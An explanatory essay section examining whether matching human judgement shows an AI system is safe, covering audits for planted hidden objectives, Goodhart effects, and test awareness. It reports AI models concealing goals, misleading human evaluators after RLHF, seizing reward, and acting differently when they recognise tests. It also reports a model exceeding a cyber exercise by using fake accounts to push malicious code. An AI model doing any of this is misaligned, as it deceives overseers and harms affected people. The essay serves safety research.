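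Some researchers favour comparing internal representations as well as answers. A network that steers by the grass beside the road might represent a bridge as very unlike a road, whereas a person would see them as similar. Comparing representations could reveal this problem before the network swerved, but only if the test pictures included a bridge.

If half of the unsafe models that passed the first test failed this comparison, the risk would fall from 5.5% to 3.0%, the same reduction as from the independent second test above. The actual reduction is probably smaller. Xu and colleagues found that image networks with similar mistakes usually have similar internals, so a model that passes one comparison is more likely to pass the other.

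An overall similarity score may also fail to reveal a model's goals, since a swindler and an honest person can represent the world in much the same way despite having different goals. Finding a goal inside a model requires searching for it specifically.

### Audits for planted goals

These calculations depend heavily on the share of unsafe models that would pass a test, but researchers can't measure that share directly without knowing which models are unsafe. They can train a model to have a known fault and see whether auditors who haven't been told about it can find it.

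In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, and to keep quiet about this aim. The model put chocolate in recipes, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. Four teams of auditors had to find the single motive behind dozens of such oddities, and three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model prompts, whereas the others had its weights and training data. Only one team was restricted in this way, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference was due to access to the weights.

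Anthropic later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the motive in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data were both essential. Without access to the training data, auditors who had text translations of the model's activations succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without those translations succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading the model's internals.

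These results all come from one planted motive. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and further training made it less likely to confess. An AI auditor investigated each version and made ten guesses at its planted behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

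The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time by chatting with the models. Its best tool used another language model to write many opening passages, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. This raised success to 58.0% without any access to internals. Tools that read or changed the activations were useful mainly for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. The table shows the results for those models alongside the earlier audits:

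| Audit | Without access to internals | With access to internals |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden motive, human teams | 0 of 1 team | 3 of 3 teams, which also had the training data |
| Hidden motive, AI auditor without training data | Under 3% | 12–15% with activations translated into text; under 3% with other tools |
| Planted behaviours learned from documents, weaker training against confessing | 40.2% by chatting; 86.6% with the best prompting tool | 46.9%, the average for five tools |

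When models had been trained more strongly not to confess, the auditor did slightly worse with the tools for reading or changing their internals than by chatting alone. The tools sometimes produced misleading clues that distracted it from asking better questions.

One of the 14 behaviours shows how easily a comparison with people could miss a fault. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally, so a tester who never claimed to work at Anthropic would have seen nothing unusual. The auditor rarely found this by chatting, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the auditor had the model write the user's messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the auditor found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

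The overall results give a rough idea of how many unsafe models might pass. The auditor missed the planted behaviour 64.5% of the time when it only chatted with the model. If 64.5% of unsafe models and 95% of safe models pass, a pass lowers the probability that a model is unsafe from 10% to about 7%. With the best tool, the auditor missed the behaviour 42% of the time, which would lower the probability to 4.7%. A similarity test could miss more unsafe models, because this auditor was specifically looking for faults.

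Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted several training methods so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often, but the quirks were still much easier to find inside some models than others. One tool identified them 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned them from another model's answers. The best results generally required comparing the model with a copy that lacked the quirk, which an auditor of a real model may not have. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that audit results correlate with measures of how realistic a planted fault is.

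Karvonen and colleagues studied unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted, like Gemma's mistake with the function. They asked an AI agent to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would alter the behaviour. With three tools for reading activations, all successful in earlier audits, the agent predicted no better than it did from the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever indicated that the first caused the second.

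Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk stands out because it appears in the activations even when the conversation has nothing to do with it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the conversation, so it doesn't stand out. They also think an AI model given a description of Claude's language switching could have guessed that faulty translations were behind it. The internal evidence did lead researchers to the faulty data, but this possibility weakens the claim that they needed it.

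Auditors have done better with models whose harmful aims show openly in their behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the three sabotage models to hide what they were doing.

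## Whether the check survives models that are trained to pass it or can recognise it

A model can pass a test it should fail without hiding anything. If a developer compares many models with human judgement and keeps those that match best, some will match for reasons unrelated to safety. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone selects or trains on it.

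### Choosing the best of a thousand

Suppose a model's similarity score is the sum of its true quality and an unrelated error. Suppose also that, across models, both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The score then has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If a developer tests 1,000 models and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will on average be about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.

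Its expected true quality is much lower:

$$\text{expected quality} = \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}} \times \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+1} \times 4.6 = 2.3$$

The developer still does better than by picking a model at random, which would give an expected quality of 0. But the winning model's quality is only half its score, and a developer who could measure quality directly would have found a model with a quality of 3.24.

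This fairly mild result depends on the error being normal, since very large values almost never occur in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they are rare but common enough to matter. The table compares normal error with a standard heavy-tailed alternative (Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to have the same variance of 1):

| Error | Models tested | Winner's typical score | Winner's expected quality |
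|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Normal | 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | 67 | 0.06 |

A score of 6.9 is so unlikely to come from normally distributed error alone that quality must have contributed about half of it. If the error is heavy-tailed, a score of 67 most likely comes from an ordinary model with one enormous error. Testing more models then makes the choice worse, because such an error becomes more likely.

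In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a similar contrast for language models trained on a reward model. If the reward model's errors are light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, developers can make the language model as useful as they like by letting training move it further from where it started. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before training. Kwa and colleagues found that errors seemed light-tailed in the reward models they examined, but they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors.

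Most similarity scores cannot exceed 1, so no model could score 67 on them. But if a few models have learned a shortcut that reproduces people's choices, they will still rank highest, whatever their quality.

### Training on the proxy

Training searches for high scores much harder than a developer choosing from a list does. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of this on reward models. Using human judgements would have required a very large number of ratings, so they used one "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and trained proxy reward models to predict its preferences. They then optimised a language model's answers against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest. As the optimisation continued, the gold-standard score first rose and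 then fell.

For reinforcement learning, they described the change in the gold score with the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the original, so it measures how far training has moved the model. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it was trained on. With invented values of $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, the gold score peaks at a $d$ of about 7.4 and returns to its starting value at about 20. Training beyond that leaves the model worse than the original, and a developer who watched only the proxy score would not know when to stop.

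Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that these methods still over-optimise, and that the same formula fits them well when GPT-4's preferences are the standard of quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far more human data could help. In their simplified model, the gain in true quality is at most

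$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among possible answers, $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to any one request. If $p$ is 0.01 and the developer goes from 100,000 comparisons to 100 million, the limit set by the data rises by only 38%.

Aouad and colleagues checked the shape of this formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion weights, which supplied up to 300,000 comparisons to proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. They liken the process to using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws from a normal distribution, much as the developer above chose among 1,000 models.

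### Answers that persuade the judges

In all three studies, another AI model stood in for the people whose approval developers want. Using real people adds a further problem, because they can be persuaded. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training on a reward meant to capture human approval taught models to convince evaluators even when the models were wrong.

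They also trained models on a reward without such mistakes. A question-answering model earned it only for a correct answer, and a programming model only for a program that passed every test. These models became more accurate, but people's approval of their work rose only slightly or even fell. In the question-answering task, the models were not rewarded for good explanations, so evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and marked themselves unsure.

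This is a problem for the claim that agreement with human judgement is evidence of safety. If evaluators compared the two kinds of model by how often they agreed with each one's answers, they could prefer the one that had learned to mislead them. The problem is smaller when people judge the items before seeing the model's answer, as in the odd-one-out task, because the model cannot persuade them.

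### Staying close to a model of people

Developers usually limit over-optimisation by penalising a language model for moving away from its base model, which learned to imitate human writing. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two models. Muttenthaler and colleagues used the same formula for their loss, with the teacher in the place of the trained model and the student in the place of the base model. If the base model would perform an act one time in a million and the trained model always performs it, the divergence is ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8. If the base model would never perform the act, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit on the divergence rules the act out.

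That would be a strong safeguard if the base model behaved exactly as decent people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that it can fail because the base model only predicts what people would do. Their argument has four steps:

1. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator does not know what people would do. It therefore gives some probability to acts that no person would take.
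2. Reinforcement learning can amplify that probability if the act earns a high reward.
3. Strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple to describe. One example is to take control of the reward and set it permanently to its highest value.
4. A careful imitator is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour, because it follows Occam's razor and treats simple explanations as more probable from the start.

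Closeness to the imitator doesn't guarantee closeness to people. Suppose people never perform some act, and the imitator performs it one time in a thousand. Measured from the people's side, the divergence between them is only 0.001, so the imitator seems very close to people. A trained model that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of 0 from it, but its divergence from people is infinite because it sometimes performs an act that people never perform.

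Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour. For each program that predicts what people do, there is another that behaves identically until some new kind of event happens, then pursues reward. This resembles Arvan's rule of telling the truth until a certain date. No record of what people did before the event can distinguish the two programs.

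If the second program is 20 bits longer than the first, the imitator gives it at least $2^{-20}$ times as much probability, or about one millionth. Switching to reward-seeking behaviour then adds at most about 13.9 nats to the trained model's divergence from the imitator. Reinforcement learning can find and amplify even behaviour this improbable, because it favours whatever earns the most reward. If the behaviour could arise only by chance, so small a probability would hardly matter, which was the weakness in Arvan's argument.

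More data about people helps very little. It changes the bound only by making the simplest event that has not yet happened more complex to describe, and that complexity grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

To test whether anything similar happens in practice, the researchers trained Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model, to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student played by an unmodified copy. A third model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, counting an empty reply as neutral, and this score determined the teacher's reward. Instead of using a penalty, they capped the teacher's total divergence from the base model over the whole conversation at either 10 or 20 units.

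The teacher learned to stay silent. With a budget of 20, it used enough divergence early on to establish a pattern of mutual silence, which then took little further divergence to continue. With a budget of 10, it did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the untrained teacher better than the budget-10 teacher 84.7% of the time, and better than the budget-20 teacher 88.7% of the time.

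A budget of 10 lets a model commit fully to behaviour that the base model would show in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers would repeatedly answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. So the teacher was probably further from people than from the base model, which imitates them. A developer who looked at averages could easily have missed this, because a budget of 10 spread over a conversation of 256 text fragments is only about 0.04 per fragment.

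The experiment supports three of the four steps but did not test the third, that strategies with nearly the maximum reward are simple. Silence was probably the best strategy for this reward, but it is not simple because it is the best. The theorem also concerns an imitator that nobody could build, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

### Changing the score but not the behaviour

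Developers can change a model's representational similarity scores while leaving its behaviour almost unchanged. Comparing internal representations is therefore not necessarily safer than comparing answers, although it might catch a model that has learned the right answers but has the wrong internals.

If we double the activations of one neuron and halve every weight that the next layer applies to it, each product stays the same, so the network gives the same output for every input. But that neuron now counts for more in any comparison that multiplies activations together, so the network's cosine similarities and its CKA score with another system can change.

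*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports an experiment in which researchers cut a trained network in two and joined the halves with an extra layer that at first changed nothing. They then trained this layer to lower the CKA similarity score between the activations on either side of the join while keeping the network accurate. The score fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed. When the researchers used such layers to match separately trained networks of one standard design, the average CKA score was 0.92. By this measure, the two sides of the join in a single network could be less similar than two separately trained networks.

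CKA can also depend heavily on a single data point. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment that started with two identical representations and moved one point in one of them. This brought their CKA score almost to zero, although the classes were still just as easy to separate.

This follows from the formula for CKA. Suppose a network treats 1,000 pictures as equally unlike one another, and somebody moves one picture very far from the rest. That picture then produces by far the largest numbers in the network's table, so the other 999 hardly affect the comparison. The score between the original and altered versions falls from 1 towards 1/√999, or about 0.03.

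The survey also describes researchers who set the CKA scores between several layers to values chosen in advance while barely changing the network's behaviour. These experiments compared networks with networks, and most of them lowered the score, whereas a developer trying to pass the check would need to raise a network's similarity score with people. Muttenthaler and colleagues raised such a score by recombining a network's activations without changing its weights. They had honest reasons and got a more useful representation, but a company under pressure to show a high score could use the same technique.

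### Models that recognise tests

A test of behaviour assumes that a model will act the same way when nobody is testing it, which is becoming harder to assume. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own figures for the share of audit transcripts in which a model treated the audit as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

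Recognising a test is not misconduct. Anthropic's published principles for Claude allow it to point out that a situation looks like a test, and ask it to behave consistently whether or not it is one. According to cheema, there is no estimate of how much Mythos 5.2's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested, or in which direction. In the post, cheema also complains that the wording of the results makes even the 43% hard to interpret.

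A 2026 incident shows why the size of the effect matters. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

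Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised that they were being evaluated. Good test results cannot settle this, because either cause would produce them.

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its models may be aware of testing more often than it believes, and argues that their misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report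 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that the company redacted nothing and that METR's conclusions did not change. METR's main reason for reassurance will weaken as models become more capable, even if their test results stay the same.

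Similarity tests are particularly exposed to this problem. Many use published pictures or scenarios, which a model may recognise. A language model that can predict what people would say can also give human-like answers, however it would behave outside the test. If unsafe models pass as often as safe ones, a pass is not evidence either way, so a developer who thought there was a 10% chance that a model was unsafe should still think so afterwards. If unsafe models were better than safe ones at imitating people, a pass would slightly raise the chance that the model was unsafe.

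### Defences and their gaps

Keeping the similarity score out of training stops gradient descent from exploiting its errors, but developers can still select models by their score. The developer who chose among 1,000 models did this, as does anyone who adjusts the training after a poor result and runs the check again. The test items can also get into the training data by accident, as may have happened with the published moral scenarios that Schröder and colleagues used.

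This defence also has a drawback, because the studies that made models more robust did so by training on human similarity judgements. A developer who trains on these judgements may get a better model but can no longer treat its similarity score as independent evidence. Li and colleagues needed a separate test to discover that their response-trained models had become easier to attack.

Fresh human data can reveal that a model scored well by chance. If the developer retests the best of the 1,000 models with new items and new participants, and the new error is unrelated to the old one, the expected score drops from 4.6 to the true value of 2.3. But some errors will recur. A model that has learned to persuade people will probably persuade the new participants too, and a model that recognises the old test may recognise the new one. Fresh data also helps only slowly when developers train on it,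 as the formula from Aouad and colleagues implies.

Combining several measures works best when their errors are independent. Averaging four scores with independent errors reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.25, which raises the winner's expected quality from 2.3 to 2.9. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the expected quality rises only to 2.5. Similarity measures often use the same pictures and participants, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Earlier research cited by Aouad and colleagues found that groups of reward models can reduce over-optimisation, but using a group does not help with a mistake that all the models share.

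Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps several plausible hypotheses about what people do and assigns each act its lowest probability under any of them. If an act has a probability of 20%, 5% and zero under three hypotheses, the imitator assigns it zero. When the hypotheses disagree, the assigned probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. As long as one of the hypotheses is correct, a trained model with a finite divergence budget can never do anything that people would never do.

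Nobody knows how to build this imitator at a practical scale. It might refuse to act very often, although in theory it asks for help less over time. Staying close to human behaviour could also limit how far a system can surpass people. A developer could approximate the imitator with a group of models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.

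None of these defences deals directly with models that recognise tests. Developers can make tests more realistic and measure how a model's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested, but they might not detect every time a model recognises a test. Ajeya Cotra of METR adds that outsiders can't easily tell whether training has taught a model to game the tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls for outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can check their conclusions.

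Developers can also monitor models in real use, where a model has less reason to think it is being tested. This catches only misbehaviour that is visible to the monitors. Examples that Anthropic left out of its public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

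## Where human judgement is a poor standard

A model could match human judgement without having trained on the test or recognised it, and still cause harm because the people it matched were wrong. It could also fail the test because it was right where people were wrong. Both problems concern the fourth step of the argument, that human judgement is the best standard available, and a more precise measure of similarity would solve neither.

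### Experts who agree about half the time

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four researchers scored each one. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals on the same question, another researcher agreed only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

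The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and Baig and colleagues looked for the causes in the transcripts. Misreadings, confusing text, ambiguity about the question and ignorance of earlier work together accounted for 37%. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new cases. In 21%, the researchers weighted or combined importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Careful reading could settle the first group and experiments might settle the second. But no fact about a proposal determines how much novelty should count, so a developer can't learn from the data which researcher the model should match.

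Averaging the ratings doesn't help much with this kind of disagreement. If half the raters give an act 10 out of 100 and the other half give it 90, a model that answers 50 matches the average but is 40 points away from every rater.

The choice of raters therefore matters a lot, and they are often drawn from a narrow group. The final version of TASTE contains 92 pairs of proposals, and the "right" answer for each pair is one researcher's preference. Baig and colleagues recruited all ten researchers through two organisations, and warn that the researchers' views may not represent the field. The moral ratings that Wynn and colleagues used all came from one country. A larger and more varied group of raters would be more representative, but it would not remove disagreement between people.

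A model can also score well by learning about its judges. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' earlier preferences, the models often relied on crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

### People are not safe either

Even unanimous human judgement would be a doubtful standard of safety, given the harm people do. Pierre Baldi, who compared a network's memory to a brain's, and Charbel-Raphael Segerie of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris both make this point. They count wars, genocides, the extinction of other species and weapons of mass destruction among the products of natural intelligence. They credit humanity's survival to layers of defence: inborn empathy, upbringing, moral principles, laws, people watching one another, and finally police and prisons.

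Only the first few of these layers shape a person's judgement. The others restrain people whose judgement has failed, or who know that something is wrong and do it anyway. A model that judged exactly as people do would have only the first few layers at best. The *NeuroAI* roadmap attributes human safety to the brain's architecture and way of learning, but if Baldi and Segerie are right, much of it comes from outside the brain. They suggest counterparts for AI, such as systems that monitor other systems, confinement and off switches.

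They also note that AI systems, unlike brains, can be copied exactly, which makes a human level of reliability less reassuring. Suppose one person in a thousand would steal from an employer given a good opportunity. A company with 10,000 employees should expect about ten thieves, and some of the other employees may notice the thefts. Now suppose the company runs 10,000 copies of a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a thief, and that all the copies behave alike. The expected number of thieves is still ten, but there is a 99.9% chance of no thieves and a 0.1% chance of 10,000, in which case there would be no honest copy to report the others.

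Baldi and Segerie concede that neither evolution nor culture has made people fully safe. They suggest that doing so may be too hard, or may be unwise because people might need to be able to fight new enemies, possibly including AI.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks people also judge nonhumans, including machines, against an inflated idea of human competence. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) calls this bias "anthropofabulation". Critics complain, for example, that deep networks need far too much data. The Go-playing program AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against versions of itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner answers that people learn from more examples than common sense supposes. Critics also complain that networks are opaque and that they find ways to collect rewards without solving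 the real problem, and Buckner replies that the same is true of people.

Similarity tests avoid part of this bias because they use the answers people actually gave, not those an ideal person would give. Inferring safety from similarity is more vulnerable to it. If people are notorious for gaming rewards, as Buckner says, a model that games them in the same ways is more human-like but no safer.

### Right answers that lower the score

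Error consistency, the measure of whether two systems go wrong on the same items, gives a flawless model a score of exactly zero. Suppose a person's accuracy is $p$, which is less than 1. The person and the model agree whenever the person is right, so their observed agreement is $p$. The agreement expected by chance is also $p$, because the model's accuracy is 1:

$$p_{exp} = p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p, \qquad \kappa = \frac{p - p}{1 - p} = 0$$

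A model that gets everything wrong also scores zero. It agrees with the person only when the person is wrong, so observed agreement and chance agreement are both $1-p$. A developer who saw only the score could not tell this model from one that gets everything right.

The score begins to suffer well before a model is perfect. The table gives the highest score a model can reach against a person who is right 90% of the time, assuming that every mistake the model makes is one the person makes too:

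| Model's accuracy | Highest possible error consistency |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.64 |
| 98% | 0.31 |
| 99% | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.00 |

This limit may explain some of the shortfall that Athreya and Malladi found in models that named silhouettes more accurately than people did. A score of zero here is not evidence of danger. But a developer who required a minimum score would reject the flawless model, and one who trained models to raise the score would teach them to make human mistakes.

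This is a practical problem because models now exceed people at some kinds of expert work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and probably no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them with web access and no human hints, at an average cost of under $3 each.

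Astra's score looked lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong for differing from the experts' solutions. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in those solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. A test that treated the experts as the standard would have counted these correct answers as wrong.

The physicists discovered their mistakes because Astra's answers differed from theirs. If Astra had made the same mistake as an expert, the answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to recheck them. Such shared errors are possible because some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their own problems. A high similarity score can therefore hide the errors people most need to find, the ones they share with the model.

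### Where experts still know better

The same physicists, Chandra and colleagues, report that AI agents don't seem to share their taste in problems. When asked to propose new problems, the agents focus on details that a person might find uninteresting. This is an impression from experience, but TASTE provides some measurements of a similar gap.

TASTE gives a model two proposals for AI safety research and tests whether it picks the one an experienced researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would make the same choice 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models they tested, Claude Fable 5, made it 60% of the time, and none of the others was clearly better than chance.

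A model that disagrees with ten researchers is not necessarily wrong, as the physics problems show, but here the low scores led Baig and colleagues to faults that would be faults by any standard. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, although the order has nothing to do with quality. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points.

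A reader on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Each model's score is also uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way because the number of pairs is small.

*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger comparison, also found that differing from people was a bad sign. It had AI agents write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature up to 2025, then compared them with the papers the same research communities published in 2026. Expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from AI, gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. These proposals seem to have been weak, not just ahead of their time, though the reviewers may share their community's blind spots.

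Similarity to experts is most useful for questions such as which research direction to choose, where a good outcome may take years to recognise. Researchers need it less when they can check an answer directly, for example by redoing a physics calculation.

### When copying people is itself a risk

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI that predicts what its user would do and then does it. This "copycat" is attractive because it should never do anything the user wouldn't do, which rules out a plot to take over the world unless the user would attempt one. Christiano objects that machines and people have different abilities, so a machine often can't copy a person exactly, and its closest copy may be useless.

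His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5% of the time. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but can knock them over just as the person does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

KL divergence, the penalty developers use to keep a language model close to its base model, can score a useless robot as closer to a person than a useful one. Suppose a person stacking blocks fails 5% of the time and never stacks them slowly. A robot that always fails has a divergence from the person of ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0. A robot that ever stacks the blocks slowly has an infinite divergence, even though its owner would much prefer it to the robot that always fails.

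A coarser comparison avoids this problem. Error consistency records only whether each attempt succeeded, so it would count slow stacking as a success and wouldn't favour constant failure. However, somebody has to decide that success matters but speed doesn't. This is easy for stacking blocks, but for a system that runs a company or a power grid, most of the difficulty is in deciding which departures from human behaviour are harmless.

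In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant raise a different concern, that knowledge of people makes a system harder to check. They imagine an AI that designs a transport network for a new city, and inspectors who examine the design and like it. If the AI knows about transport but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also has a detailed model of what people approve of, the design may look good because the AI has fitted it to the inspectors' preferences. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

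Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose 20% of an AI's designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 69% of approved designs are good. If the AI's knowledge of people makes inspectors approve 60% of the bad designs, the figure falls to 27%. Such an AI might also produce more good designs, because it understands passengers better, but it would have to raise their share from 20% to 60% to bring the figure back to 69%.

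Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. If a developer accidentally reverses the sign of an AI's goal, so that it seeks what it should avoid, the result could be far worse when the goal concerns human welfare than when it concerns solving puzzles. An AI that can predict people's mistakes is also better able to hide things from them or manipulate them.

Wynn and colleagues showed that human-like representations helped a simple learner extend a prohibition to new acts. Such representations might equally help a more capable system work out which acts people would overlook. Wynn and colleagues did not test for this, and their learner had nothing to gain from deceiving anyone.

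Avoiding human models also has drawbacks, as Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge. A transport network for people is hard to specify without referring to people, and an AI that knows nothing about what humans want is hard to use well. Human oversight of an AI's reasoning would also tend to teach the AI about its overseers. Language models learn from human writing, so avoiding human models is largely no longer an option for them. The argument for avoiding them is stronger for systems that could learn elsewhere, such as in virtual worlds.

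### Attempts to repair the standard

One remedy is to compare models with people only where people are reliable. When Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that researchers had discussed and felt strongly confident about, agreement with other researchers was 68%. Agreement rose to 83% when they also required the two proposals' scores to differ by at least 2 points, but this left only 18 of the 58 pairs, the ones where the researchers saw the clearest difference.

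If a safety test uses only questions on which people agree, passing it is almost no evidence that a model is safe, because most dangerous models could probably give the accepted answers. Almost everyone agrees that poisoning a city's water is wrong, for example, so a chatbot that disagreed would be alarming, but a dangerous one could still agree. People can also agree on an answer that is wrong. If a developer keeps only the items that people get right, matching people is the same as being accurate, so the human comparison adds nothing.

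Panels and considered judgements should at least reduce careless mistakes. The evidence from TASTE is limited, because discussion alone did not bring the researchers closer to colleagues outside the conversation. Across all levels of confidence, agreement with those colleagues was 53% before discussion and 49% after. Agreement rose only for strongly confident judgements, from 59% to 68%, and with about 70 judgements in each group, that rise could be due to chance.

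Larger panels help only if their members are usually right. If 15 people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 95% of the time. If a question misleads most people and each is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 5% of the time. A panel therefore evens out individual mistakes but makes a shared bias look like a firm result. Discussion can make this worse, since people who have talked to one another no longer judge independently.

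The most ambitious remedy is to match people's values but not their errors, so that a model could be far better than people at physics and still pursue what they want. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish people's actual preferences, which are what they would want on reflection, from the procedures for evaluating those preferences. Approval, ratings and choices are only proxies for actual preferences, and people give them with limited information and time. Matching values is difficult because a developer still has to collect ratings or choices, which include people's errors.

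Developers could instead investigate each disagreement, as the physicists did, without assuming that either side is wrong. This would work for moral questions when somebody has overlooked a fact. A person who condemns a medical trial might change their mind on learning that the patients had agreed to it. But people may also change their minds because a model is persuasive, and Wen and colleagues found that training for human approval can make models more convincing when they are wrong. The physicists could guard against this by redoing the calculation, but on a question of values, people may have no independent way to tell whether a model has corrected a mistake or only persuaded them.
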